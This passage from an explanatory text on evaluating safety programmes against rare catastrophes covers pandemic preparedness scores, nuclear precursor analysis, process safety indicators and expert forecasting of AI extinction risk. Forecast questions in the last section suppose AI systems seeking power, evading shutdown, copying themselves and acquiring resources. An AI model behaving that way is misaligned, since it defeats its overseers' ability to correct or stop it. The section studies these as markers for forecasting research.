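All these methods start from cases with records of both the marker and the outcome. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every recorded outcome is "no catastrophe". A model fitted to those records will predict zero risk with or without the safeguard, so the estimated effect of any programme will be zero, whether or not it works.

Allowing for chance does not help much. Suppose that facilities with the safeguard have run for a total of 300 years without a disaster, and so have facilities without it. By the rule of three, the yearly risk in each group could be as high as about 1 per cent. The safeguard could therefore lower the yearly risk by up to one percentage point or raise it by up to one point, so evaluators can't even be sure of the sign of the second factor in the product formula.

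When a catastrophe is too rare to count, evaluators can count a smaller event instead, such as infections among laboratory staff. This relies on the strong assumption that a safeguard works against the catastrophe the same way it works against the smaller event. The assumption fails for better gloves, which can prevent staff infections but won't stop somebody from stealing a virus.

The formula is still useful because it shows what evaluators would have to believe. Anyone who claims that a 20-point rise in adoption cut a century's risk by 0.2 points is also claiming that adoption removes one percentage point of risk. Critics can ask for the source of that number, which will be a theory or an expert's judgement. Readers are better off knowing that than taking the adoption figures as evidence about the catastrophe.

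### Pandemic preparedness scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, a set of markers of countries' preparedness for outbreaks, came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American charity that works on nuclear and biological threats), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems and international commitments, and wider political and social risks. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

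The World Health Organization (WHO) already had its own tool, the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts help a country assess itself in 19 areas. Ninety-six countries had volunteered for it by the time researchers compared its scores with COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports that the WHO intended it to help each country follow its own progress, not to rank countries. Even so, its scores agree fairly well with those of the Global Health Security Index, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

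#### The early studies

The first results contradicted the index's rankings. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared 36 mostly wealthy countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), using data for 15 May 2020. They ranked each country on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. Countries the index had placed higher tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. The United States came 32nd of the 36 and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand came first, though it had shared 35th place in the full index.

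This was a crude test. Recoveries made up a quarter of the ranking, and the data were so poor that they listed more recoveries than cases for New Zealand. The ranking in mid-May 2020 also depended heavily on where the virus had arrived first.

Haider and colleagues looked at more countries and followed reported deaths until 1 July 2020. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation. After they adjusted for other differences between countries, including the share of people aged 65 and over, neither score had a clear relationship with deaths, positive or negative. Each extra percentage point in the share of older people was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

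They also checked whether well-prepared countries found their first cases sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases linked to travel from China. The risk of importing an infection by air explained most of the differences in timing, and the preparedness scores explained very little.

#### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Haider and colleagues could count only deaths that governments had reported, and well-prepared countries are better at detecting COVID-19 deaths. If COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in a country that records 90 per cent of the deaths, and 2,000 per million in one that records 20 per cent, the official figures will be 900 and 400. The country with half the death rate will appear to have more than twice the other's. Better reporting distorted a marker in the biosafety programme in the same way, but here it distorts the measured outcome.

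Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. In place of reported deaths they used excess deaths, meaning the number of deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 beyond what would have been normal. To allow for age, they worked out how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate, and then calculated

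mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American rates for each age

A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as its age structure would suggest.

Adjusting for age changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from 0.11, which could easily have been chance, to −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to lose fewer people. Much of this association remained when Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income. Each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, and the worldwide average ratio was 1.79.

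Other studies also suggest that the early results were misleading. A 2024 analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, held income constant and made the other adjustments one at a time. For every extra ten points on the index, reported death rates 300 days after a country's first case were 3 per cent higher. After adjustment for missing data, the rates were 7 per cent lower, and after adjustment for age as well, they were 10 per cent lower, which is only just distinguishable from no effect. At 100 days, the fully adjusted rates were 16 per cent lower, a clearer effect. Higher overall scores on the WHO evaluation were also associated with fewer deaths after full adjustment.

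Timing mattered too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The index's correlation with deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Depending on the month, someone testing the index on those countries could have concluded that it was harmful, useless or good. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the puzzle largely to oversimplified analysis, misclassified deaths, older populations and the earlier arrival of the virus in highly developed countries.

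#### What remains disputed

It seems fairly safe to say that preparation did not make things worse, but it is much less certain that it saved lives. The best reason for doubt comes from Ledesma and colleagues' own checks. Many countries do not register all deaths, so researchers estimate excess deaths with statistical models. The main analysis used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates by the WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship with the index disappeared.

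They point out that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which would bring back some of the old bias. That may be right, but a model can also introduce bias in the opposite direction. If it fills gaps in a poor country's death records using facts such as weak health care, and those facts also lower the country's preparedness score, then part of the correlation comes from the model rather than the pandemic. Choosing between the estimates would require better death records from the countries where they are least reliable.

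One part of the index, the risk environment, remained associated with lower mortality in all three sets of estimates. It covers matters such as how effective the government is, how unequal the society is and how far people trust their leaders, which few pandemic programmes can do much to change. The most robust result is therefore about how well a society is governed, and it offers less support for spending on laboratories or emergency plans.

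The American case fits this reading. The United States had the highest score overall but only the 30th-best risk environment among 57 high-income countries, and 40 of those countries had a lower mortality ratio. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest ratios. Ledesma and colleagues credit strong, well-coordinated responses, but all three countries are also islands, which makes it easier to keep a virus out.

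According to the GHS Index website, the researchers behind the 2023 study came from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. The Initiative's involvement also raises a question about the study's independence. That is a reason to want confirmation from other researchers, although the team did publish the checks that count against its conclusion.

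Even a firm correlation would not show what happens when a country raises its score. Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparing for pandemics is effective in reducing deaths, and that countries can use the individual capacities as a list of things to improve. They compared different countries over the same two years, adjusting for income per person. Countries with good emergency plans probably have competent officials, who would have helped in a pandemic with or without a plan. A foundation that pays a weak government to write a plan may raise the score and change nothing else, like the programme that persuaded careless laboratories to install a useless safeguard.

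The index had tracked outcomes more closely for ordinary diseases. The PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that in data from before COVID-19 the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases was 4.8 per cent lower for each ten-point rise in the score. That finding has the same weakness, since rich and well-run countries have both higher scores and fewer such deaths. It also shows the risk of assuming that everyday infections and pandemics are comparable. Someone who had validated the index on everyday infections in 2019 would have expected countries with higher scores to do clearly better in 2020, but years later researchers were still arguing about whether they had. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe the differences between countries as incompletely explained.

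COVID-19 was in some ways a good test of the scores, because it struck nearly every country within months, caused enough deaths to measure, and came just after the scores had been published. But the results come from one virus that mainly killed old people, and they may not apply to a disease that kills children or is released deliberately. A better test of preparedness work would compare countries whose scores rose because of a particular programme with similar countries that the programme had not reached. Researchers could set up that comparison now, but they couldn't complete it until another pandemic occurred.

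## Barriers, near misses and the arithmetic of accident risk

Health researchers had to wait for a pandemic to test preparedness scores. Reactor and refinery engineers try to avoid this wait by splitting an accident into a starting event and a series of barriers, the safeguards that must all fail before the accident can happen. Starting events and single barrier failures are often common enough to count, so engineers can combine their rates to estimate how often an accident that nobody has yet seen would happen.

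### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. Suppose workers at a chemical plant overfill a tank of flammable liquid once in ten years. An alarm should prompt an operator to stop the pump. If that fails, an automatic cut-off should stop it, and if the cut-off also fails, drains should carry the spill away before it explodes. Each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others.

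| What happens after the overfill | Frequency per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm works | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 11 years |
| The alarm fails, the cut-off works | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 111 years |
| Both fail, the drains work | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 1,111 years |
| All three fail and the liquid explodes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

Nobody could check the last line by waiting for accidents. But a manager who tests each barrier 1,000 times should see about 100 failures of each, enough to estimate its failure rate to within about two percentage points.

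A fault tree works backwards, from a failure to the things that could cause it. It is the subject of a standard guide that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the tank example, the cut-off fails if its valve jams or if it has no power, and it has no power only if the mains and the backup battery both fail. If the valve jams 6 per cent of the time, the mains are off in 20 per cent of overfills and the battery is flat 20 per cent of the time, then

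chance of no power = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

chance that the cut-off fails = 1 − (0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 0.10

Evaluators can use these trees to quantify the arrows in a theory of change. If a training programme improves operators' response to the alarm, so that the alarm barrier fails 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, explosions become half as likely, at one in 20,000 years. This gives evaluators of rare disasters an estimate of how much a marker matters to the goal, which is the part of the product formula they usually lack.

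Organisations have not always welcomed the results of quantitative risk analysis. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. That result discouraged the agency from doing more such analysis until after the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates gives the right answer only if the barriers fail independently. A flood could cut the power to the alarm and the cut-off and also fill the drains. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a shared cause of some kind defeats all three barriers in 1 per cent of overfills, and that in the other 99 per cent they fail independently as before. The yearly risk is then

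0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times the earlier figure, or one explosion in 910 years.

| | Independent barriers | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.00010 | 0.00110 |
| Yearly risk after halving one barrier's failure rate | 0.00005 | 0.00105 |
| Reduction in risk | 50% | About 5% |

The training still prevents almost exactly as many explosions as before, about one every 20,000 years, but its managers can now claim to have removed only a twentieth of the risk instead of half. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would cut the risk by about 45 per cent.

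Testing the barriers one at a time would probably not reveal the shared cause, because it raises each barrier's failure rate only from 10 to 10.9 per cent of overfills, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. Testing all three together is much more informative, since they would all fail about 11 times in 1,000 tests instead of once. Even then, the tests have to take place in conditions where the shared cause can operate. If it is flooding, for example, tests run only on dry days would not detect it.

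Shared causes are often ordinary. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) includes a 1975 case at Kewaunee, in Wisconsin, where resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency pumps that feed the steam generators. That year, an engineer at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled every emergency core cooling system for one reactor. A cut to the maintenance budget can also be a shared cause, since it may weaken all of a company's barriers at once.

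Analysts can include the shared causes of failure they know about, and the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, covers how to model them. They cannot include causes nobody has thought of. The reliability of a very low estimate of accident risk therefore depends on how well analysts have searched for ways the barriers might fail together, and including a fourth or fifth barrier in the calculation does not improve that search.

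### Scoring nuclear near misses

A near miss, in which some barriers fail but no accident follows, gives evidence about how several barriers perform in real conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has collected and scored such events at nuclear plants since 1979 and calls them accident sequence precursors.

The main score is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what went wrong. Analysts take the failures that occurred as fixed and assume the equipment that worked could have failed. Without that assumption, every near miss would score zero. In the tank example, an overfill in which the alarm and the cut-off failed but the drains worked would score 0.1 if the barriers were independent. With the shared cause included in the model, it would score 0.55, because two failures together are evidence that the shared cause was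 present. The score therefore depends heavily on the analyst's model.

Sometimes a safeguard is broken for a while but nothing happens to call on it. Analysts then estimate how much this added to the probability of core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 50 years. Its remaining safeguards then fail one time in 10,000 if all the emergency generators work, and one time in 1,000 if a generator is broken. A generator that stays broken for 96 days adds

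(96 / 365) × (1 / 50) × (0.001 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.000005

or about five in a million.

The NRC's usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million. It calls events of at least one in 10,000 "important" and those of at least one in 1,000 "significant", and reports the significant ones to Congress. Some plants have a higher threshold for events that shut down the reactor, to exclude routine shutdowns. A transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, scored six in a million in 2024 but did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

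The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that nuclear plants sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 165 event reports in 2024. Screening left 24 for analysis. Nine of those were precursors, and an inspection added a tenth. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began.

A low count of precursors does not necessarily mean a low risk. Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk from precursors, so the count mostly reflects events that add little risk. Hunter found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors, and takes this as evidence that the industry's safety work and the NRC's oversight remain effective. The data do not support that conclusion for the most serious events. If important precursors occurred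 at an average rate of four per decade, there would still be a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer in ten years.

Adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how often to expect accidents. For the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Most of this came from three events. On the NRC's present scores, the Browns Ferry fire counts as 0.4 of an accident and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, in California, counts as 0.3. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, counts as 1 because it did damage the core. The three scores add up to 1.7 accidents in a little over 400 reactor-years,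 or about four per 1,000.

For 1980 and 1981 the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, a history of the programme, reports that analysts attributed the fall to more reliable systems and added safeguards. These probably helped, since regulators ordered many changes after Three Mile Island. But the United States had only about 140 reactor-years of operation in those two years. Even at the earlier rate, there was roughly a one in three chance that no event as serious as those three would occur in that time.

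### The warning from Davis-Besse

Operators at Three Mile Island might have prevented the accident if they had learned from a near miss 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A water-level reading rose even though the reactor was losing water, and operators, apparently relying on that reading, wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and was not seriously damaged.

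The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, in a reactor by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a misleading indicator light. Worried that the system was filling with water, they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve leaked for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

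An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that the event at Davis-Besse could well have exposed the core if the plant had been at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also pointed out the danger, but neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told the other plants what operators should do.

The precursor programme did not exist in 1977, and a score might not have helped. The NRC's list now gives the event a score of one in 1,000, just enough to be "significant", while Rancho Seco and Browns Ferry have scores hundreds of times higher. Such a score estimates how close one reactor came to damage on one occasion. Davis-Besse mattered most because operators at other plants would probably make the same mistake, possibly at full power. Evaluators who rank near misses only by score could easily put an event like this near the bottom.

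### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Much of the safety industry has relied on a simpler rule. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird used about 1.75 million accident reports to propose a different triangle, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Many managers concluded from the triangles that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

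The evidence does not support a fixed ratio. Heinrich's original case files have apparently not survived, so nobody can check his figures, and Bird's figures are different. Official American statistics also show the ratio changing. Recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 69 per cent, from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 2.8 in 2019, while deaths at work fell by only a third, from about 5.2 to 3.5 per 100,000 workers. The number of recorded cases for each death therefore fell from roughly 1,700 to 800. Employers may have become less willing to record injuries, which would explain some of the difference, but would also make the count of minor injuries an even worse guide to the risk of death.

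The ratio of minor to major accidents varies because the two often have different causes. Suppose 95 of every 100 injuries at a refinery come from falls, cuts and strains, and five from leaks and fires. A campaign for better boots and tidier floors that halves the first group will cut total injuries by 47.5 per cent without changing the chance of an explosion.

Small events are better evidence about large ones when they lie on the same causal path. A stuck valve is better evidence about the risk of a meltdown than a worker tripping in the car park, because a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown. The NRC's programme is based on this more modest claim, which requires analysts to identify the barriers each event got past instead of applying one ratio to all events.

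### The Texas City explosion and process safety indicators

The recorded injury rate at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, fell in the years before 2005. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The level gauge gave a false reading and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid and vapour shot out of a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The dead were all contractors in or near temporary offices that BP had put close to the unit.

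An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Earlier incidents were better evidence of that risk. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable vapour eight times between 1994 and 2004. Most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years had also involved abnormally high liquid levels, but BP had not investigated them as near misses. The injury rate was a poor guide to deaths too, since three workers had died in accidents at the refinery in 2004.

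The board recommended that the industry develop indicators of "process safety", meaning the control of dangerous materials and energy rather than the prevention of injuries such as falls. The American Petroleum Institute published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754). It has four tiers, shown here for the plant with the tank.

| Tier | What companies count | Example at the tank |
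|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a high threshold amount | A spill that catches fire and puts a worker in hospital |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A spill below the Tier 1 threshold that the drains carry away |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | An overfill that the automatic cut-off stops |
| 4 | How well staff and managers maintain the barriers | Overdue tests of the alarm |

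Events in the lower tiers are usually more common, so companies can track them at a single site, but they are further from the disaster. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly but choose most of their own Tier 3 and 4 measures, so these are hard to compare between companies.

Evidence that such indicators predict major accidents is thin. In a 2016 review of the literature on process safety indicators, Paul Swuste and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet". Some results for intermediate outcomes are encouraging. In 2011 Trond Kongsvik and colleagues reported that Norwegian offshore installations where workers rated the safety climate worse tended to have more oil and gas leaks. This evidence is useful because a leak can lead to an explosion, but it does not show how many explosions a reduction in leaks would prevent.

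Direct evidence that an indicator predicts major explosions would take a very long time to collect. Suppose a country has 130 refineries, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion in any year. Ten explosions would take about 77 years. If the half of refineries with worse indicator scores had twice the risk of the others, they would probably have about seven of the ten explosions. But even if the indicator were useless, that half would have seven or more 17 per cent of the time by chance. Researchers who test indicators against leaks are therefore using leaks as a surrogate for explosions, with little chance of checking whether the surrogate is valid.

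Process safety indicators are still useful. An overdue alarm test directly concerns a barrier against explosions, while a low injury rate may have nothing to do with one. Companies have continued to confuse the two kinds of measure. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and its contractor Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that had gone seven years without a lost-time injury. The well blew out during the visit, killing 11 workers.

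### What a rise in near-miss reports means

Near-miss counts, like the exposure counts in the biosafety programme, can make better reporting look like more danger. Suppose reports at a plant rise from 40 to 60 in a year. If staff reported 20 per cent of near misses in both years, the true number rose from 200 to 300 and the plant became more dangerous. If a new manager stopped punishing people for mistakes and the share reported rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the true number fell from 200 to 150. Both explanations fit the same counts, and the same problem affects counts of reported incidents involving AI systems.

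In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that passengers on major American airlines with more minor incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of death. This may be because careful airlines record more of what goes wrong. There were so few fatal crashes that the finding is weak evidence for any general rule, but it is a reason to be wary of rewarding airlines for reporting fewer incidents.

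A change in the counting rules can also produce a false trend. The NRC's programme counted 63 precursors in 1987, including 30 that scored below one in a million. The next year's report counted only those above that score and found 32. The like-for-like figures were 33 and 32, but the published totals make it look as though near misses had halved. Partly because of such changes, Sattison advises against using the programme's reports to work out overall risk trends. He argues that a good precursor programme should keep its criteria constant and separate real improvements in safety from changes in the programme.

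Nuclear plants can hide events less easily than most workplaces. The law requires them to report failures of safety functions, penalties are severe, and NRC inspectors work at every plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, Minarick and Kukielka warned that differences in reporting between plants and changes in the requirements over time might have biased their results.

Where reporting is voluntary, evaluators can look for events that are hard to conceal. Automatic logs record when a cut-off valve closes, whether or not anyone fills in a form, and serious events are harder to hide than trivial ones. If reports of minor leaks double while large leaks and automatic shutdowns stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If all three rise together, the plant has probably become more dangerous. Evaluators can also interview a random sample of workers about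 the past month and compare their answers with the reports.

Even when every near miss is reported, managers must still decide whether a near miss means that the barriers work or that they are failing. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss were more willing to take a risk than people who did not, apparently because they treated it as a success. Earlier start-ups at Texas City were easy to read as successes, because the tower had overfilled and nobody had died.

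## Choosing markers by how much they would change a forecast

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will melt down because valves and pumps fail often enough to count. Most catastrophes without precedent, including one caused by artificial intelligence (AI), have no such record of component failures. Evaluators can instead ask informed people how likely they think the catastrophe is, and how much each of several events that might come before it would change that estimate. The events that would change it most are candidates for markers. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a formula for ranking such events and tried it in two studies of AI risk.

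### The value of information

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance. She thinks that an early event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that it would raise her forecast to 3 per cent. These numbers also fix her forecast if the event does not happen, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 1 per cent:

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × x = 1

x = 0.5 per cent

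The same rule limits how far an event can raise a forecast. An event with a 20 per cent chance of happening cannot raise a 1 per cent forecast above 5 per cent, because 0.2 × 5 per cent is already 1 per cent.

The institute measures the size of each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a change from p to q it is

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

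The value of information (VOI) is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers. If U is the catastrophe and c is the early event,

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

In the example, D is 0.01316 for the rise to 3 per cent and 0.00155 for the fall to 0.5 per cent, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.01316 + 0.8 × 0.00155 ≈ 0.0039

That number is hard to interpret alone. The institute therefore divides it by the value of an infallible oracle who could reveal whether the catastrophe will happen:

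−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.056 when p is 1 per cent

The early event is worth about 7 per cent of the oracle (0.0039 / 0.056). The table compares it with two other invented events.

| Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

An event that would raise the forecast fiftyfold is less than half as useful as one that would triple it, because the fiftyfold event will almost certainly not happen and its absence would hardly change the forecast. It may still be worth watching for as a warning, but it is a poor marker of progress from year to year.

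### Asking experts for early signs

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting short-term events.

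Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a forecast of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by about 2030 and would change that forecast a lot. The interviewee chose the best of these and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events with a forecast at the end of each branch. Like backward mapping, the method starts from the final outcome, but the events need only be signs of that outcome, not causes.

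The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. One expert's worry about people losing control of their lives to AI became a question that would get a "yes" if, among other possibilities, AI systems kept at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts rated random selections from the shortlist. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, and the experts put it at 17 per cent.

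| Event | By | Share of the oracle's value: superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people, and a panel finds the world's response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique in modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
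| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think that a virus or bacterium able to cause extinction will be feasible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and reliably "aligned", meaning that it does what people intend | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites. The highest-scoring of these, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28 per cent. Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).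 Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, so it is not surprising that the interviews did better. Website users choose questions that interest them, and nobody had filtered those questions for how informative they were. The researchers had chosen most of the interview questions using quick ratings by the same eight superforecasters, though they also included two at random from the low scorers.

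Even so, the method seems to find better questions than popularity does, though it is much less reliable at ranking the good ones. No difference between any two interview questions was statistically significant. The 2030 question about people being shut out of their money and elections ranked first because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their forecast from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent if it happened. The question had about 25 per cent of the oracle's value for that person and about 0.5 per cent on average for the other seven. Without that one answer, the overall advantage for 2030 questions would fall from ninefold to about sixfold.

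Evaluators would normally watch several markers together, so McCaslin and colleagues also asked about all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. The average forecast of the seven superforecasters was by then 0.94 per cent. They would raise it about elevenfold if all four events happened and cut it to about a third if none did. A set of markers can therefore be much more informative than any single marker, at least for these seven people. The method is laborious, since the researchers needed over 20 interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of surveys.

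### Asking people who disagree

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people on opposite sides of a dispute, with 22 participants (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Half were "sceptics", who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other half were "concerned" specialists. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

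The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs on video calls. They looked for "cruxes", early questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas, from which the researchers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

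| Event by 2030 | Share of the oracle's value: median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own forecasts of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war with each other for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Independent testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.35% | 0.90% |
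| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before their release | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. This is reasonable, because respected colleagues usually change their minds for a reason. But such a change is a poor marker for a programme, because a charity could persuade three researchers to be more optimistic without making anyone safer.

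Participants disagreed about which question was best, so each participant's own best question was usually worth more than the table suggests. For the median concerned participant, that question was worth about 5 per cent of the oracle, and for the median sceptic about 10 per cent. At 7 per cent, the invented event at the start of this section would have made a good question.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much a sceptic and a concerned participant should expect the answer to each question to narrow the gap between their forecasts. They call this the value of discrimination, and calculated it for all 121 pairs. The best question by this measure was whether independent testers, such as METR, would find dangerous abilities in AI systems. In the median pair, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant's was 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the testers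 found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more. If they did not, it would shrink to about 19. Since both thought a "no" more likely, they could expect the answer to narrow the gap by about one point, or 5 per cent.

Even the best early question would leave about 95 per cent of the median pair's disagreement in place. One reason is that the groups disagree mainly about timing over the next four centuries, and a question due by 2030 can settle little of that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent respectively, of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years.

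Discussion did not close the gap either. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited a stronger response to AI risk from governments and the public, not anything the sceptics said. News from outside the study may therefore have narrowed the gap more in two months than the best question was expected to by 2030.

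### Will forecasters change their minds as they said?

Most of the early questions in both studies run until 2030. Some could resolve "yes" sooner, but none can resolve "no" before the deadline, and forecasters thought "no" was more likely for many of them. A few interviewees suggested events for 2026 or 2027, but none of the interview questions that the superforecasters rated in full closes before 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new forecasts once the answers are known.

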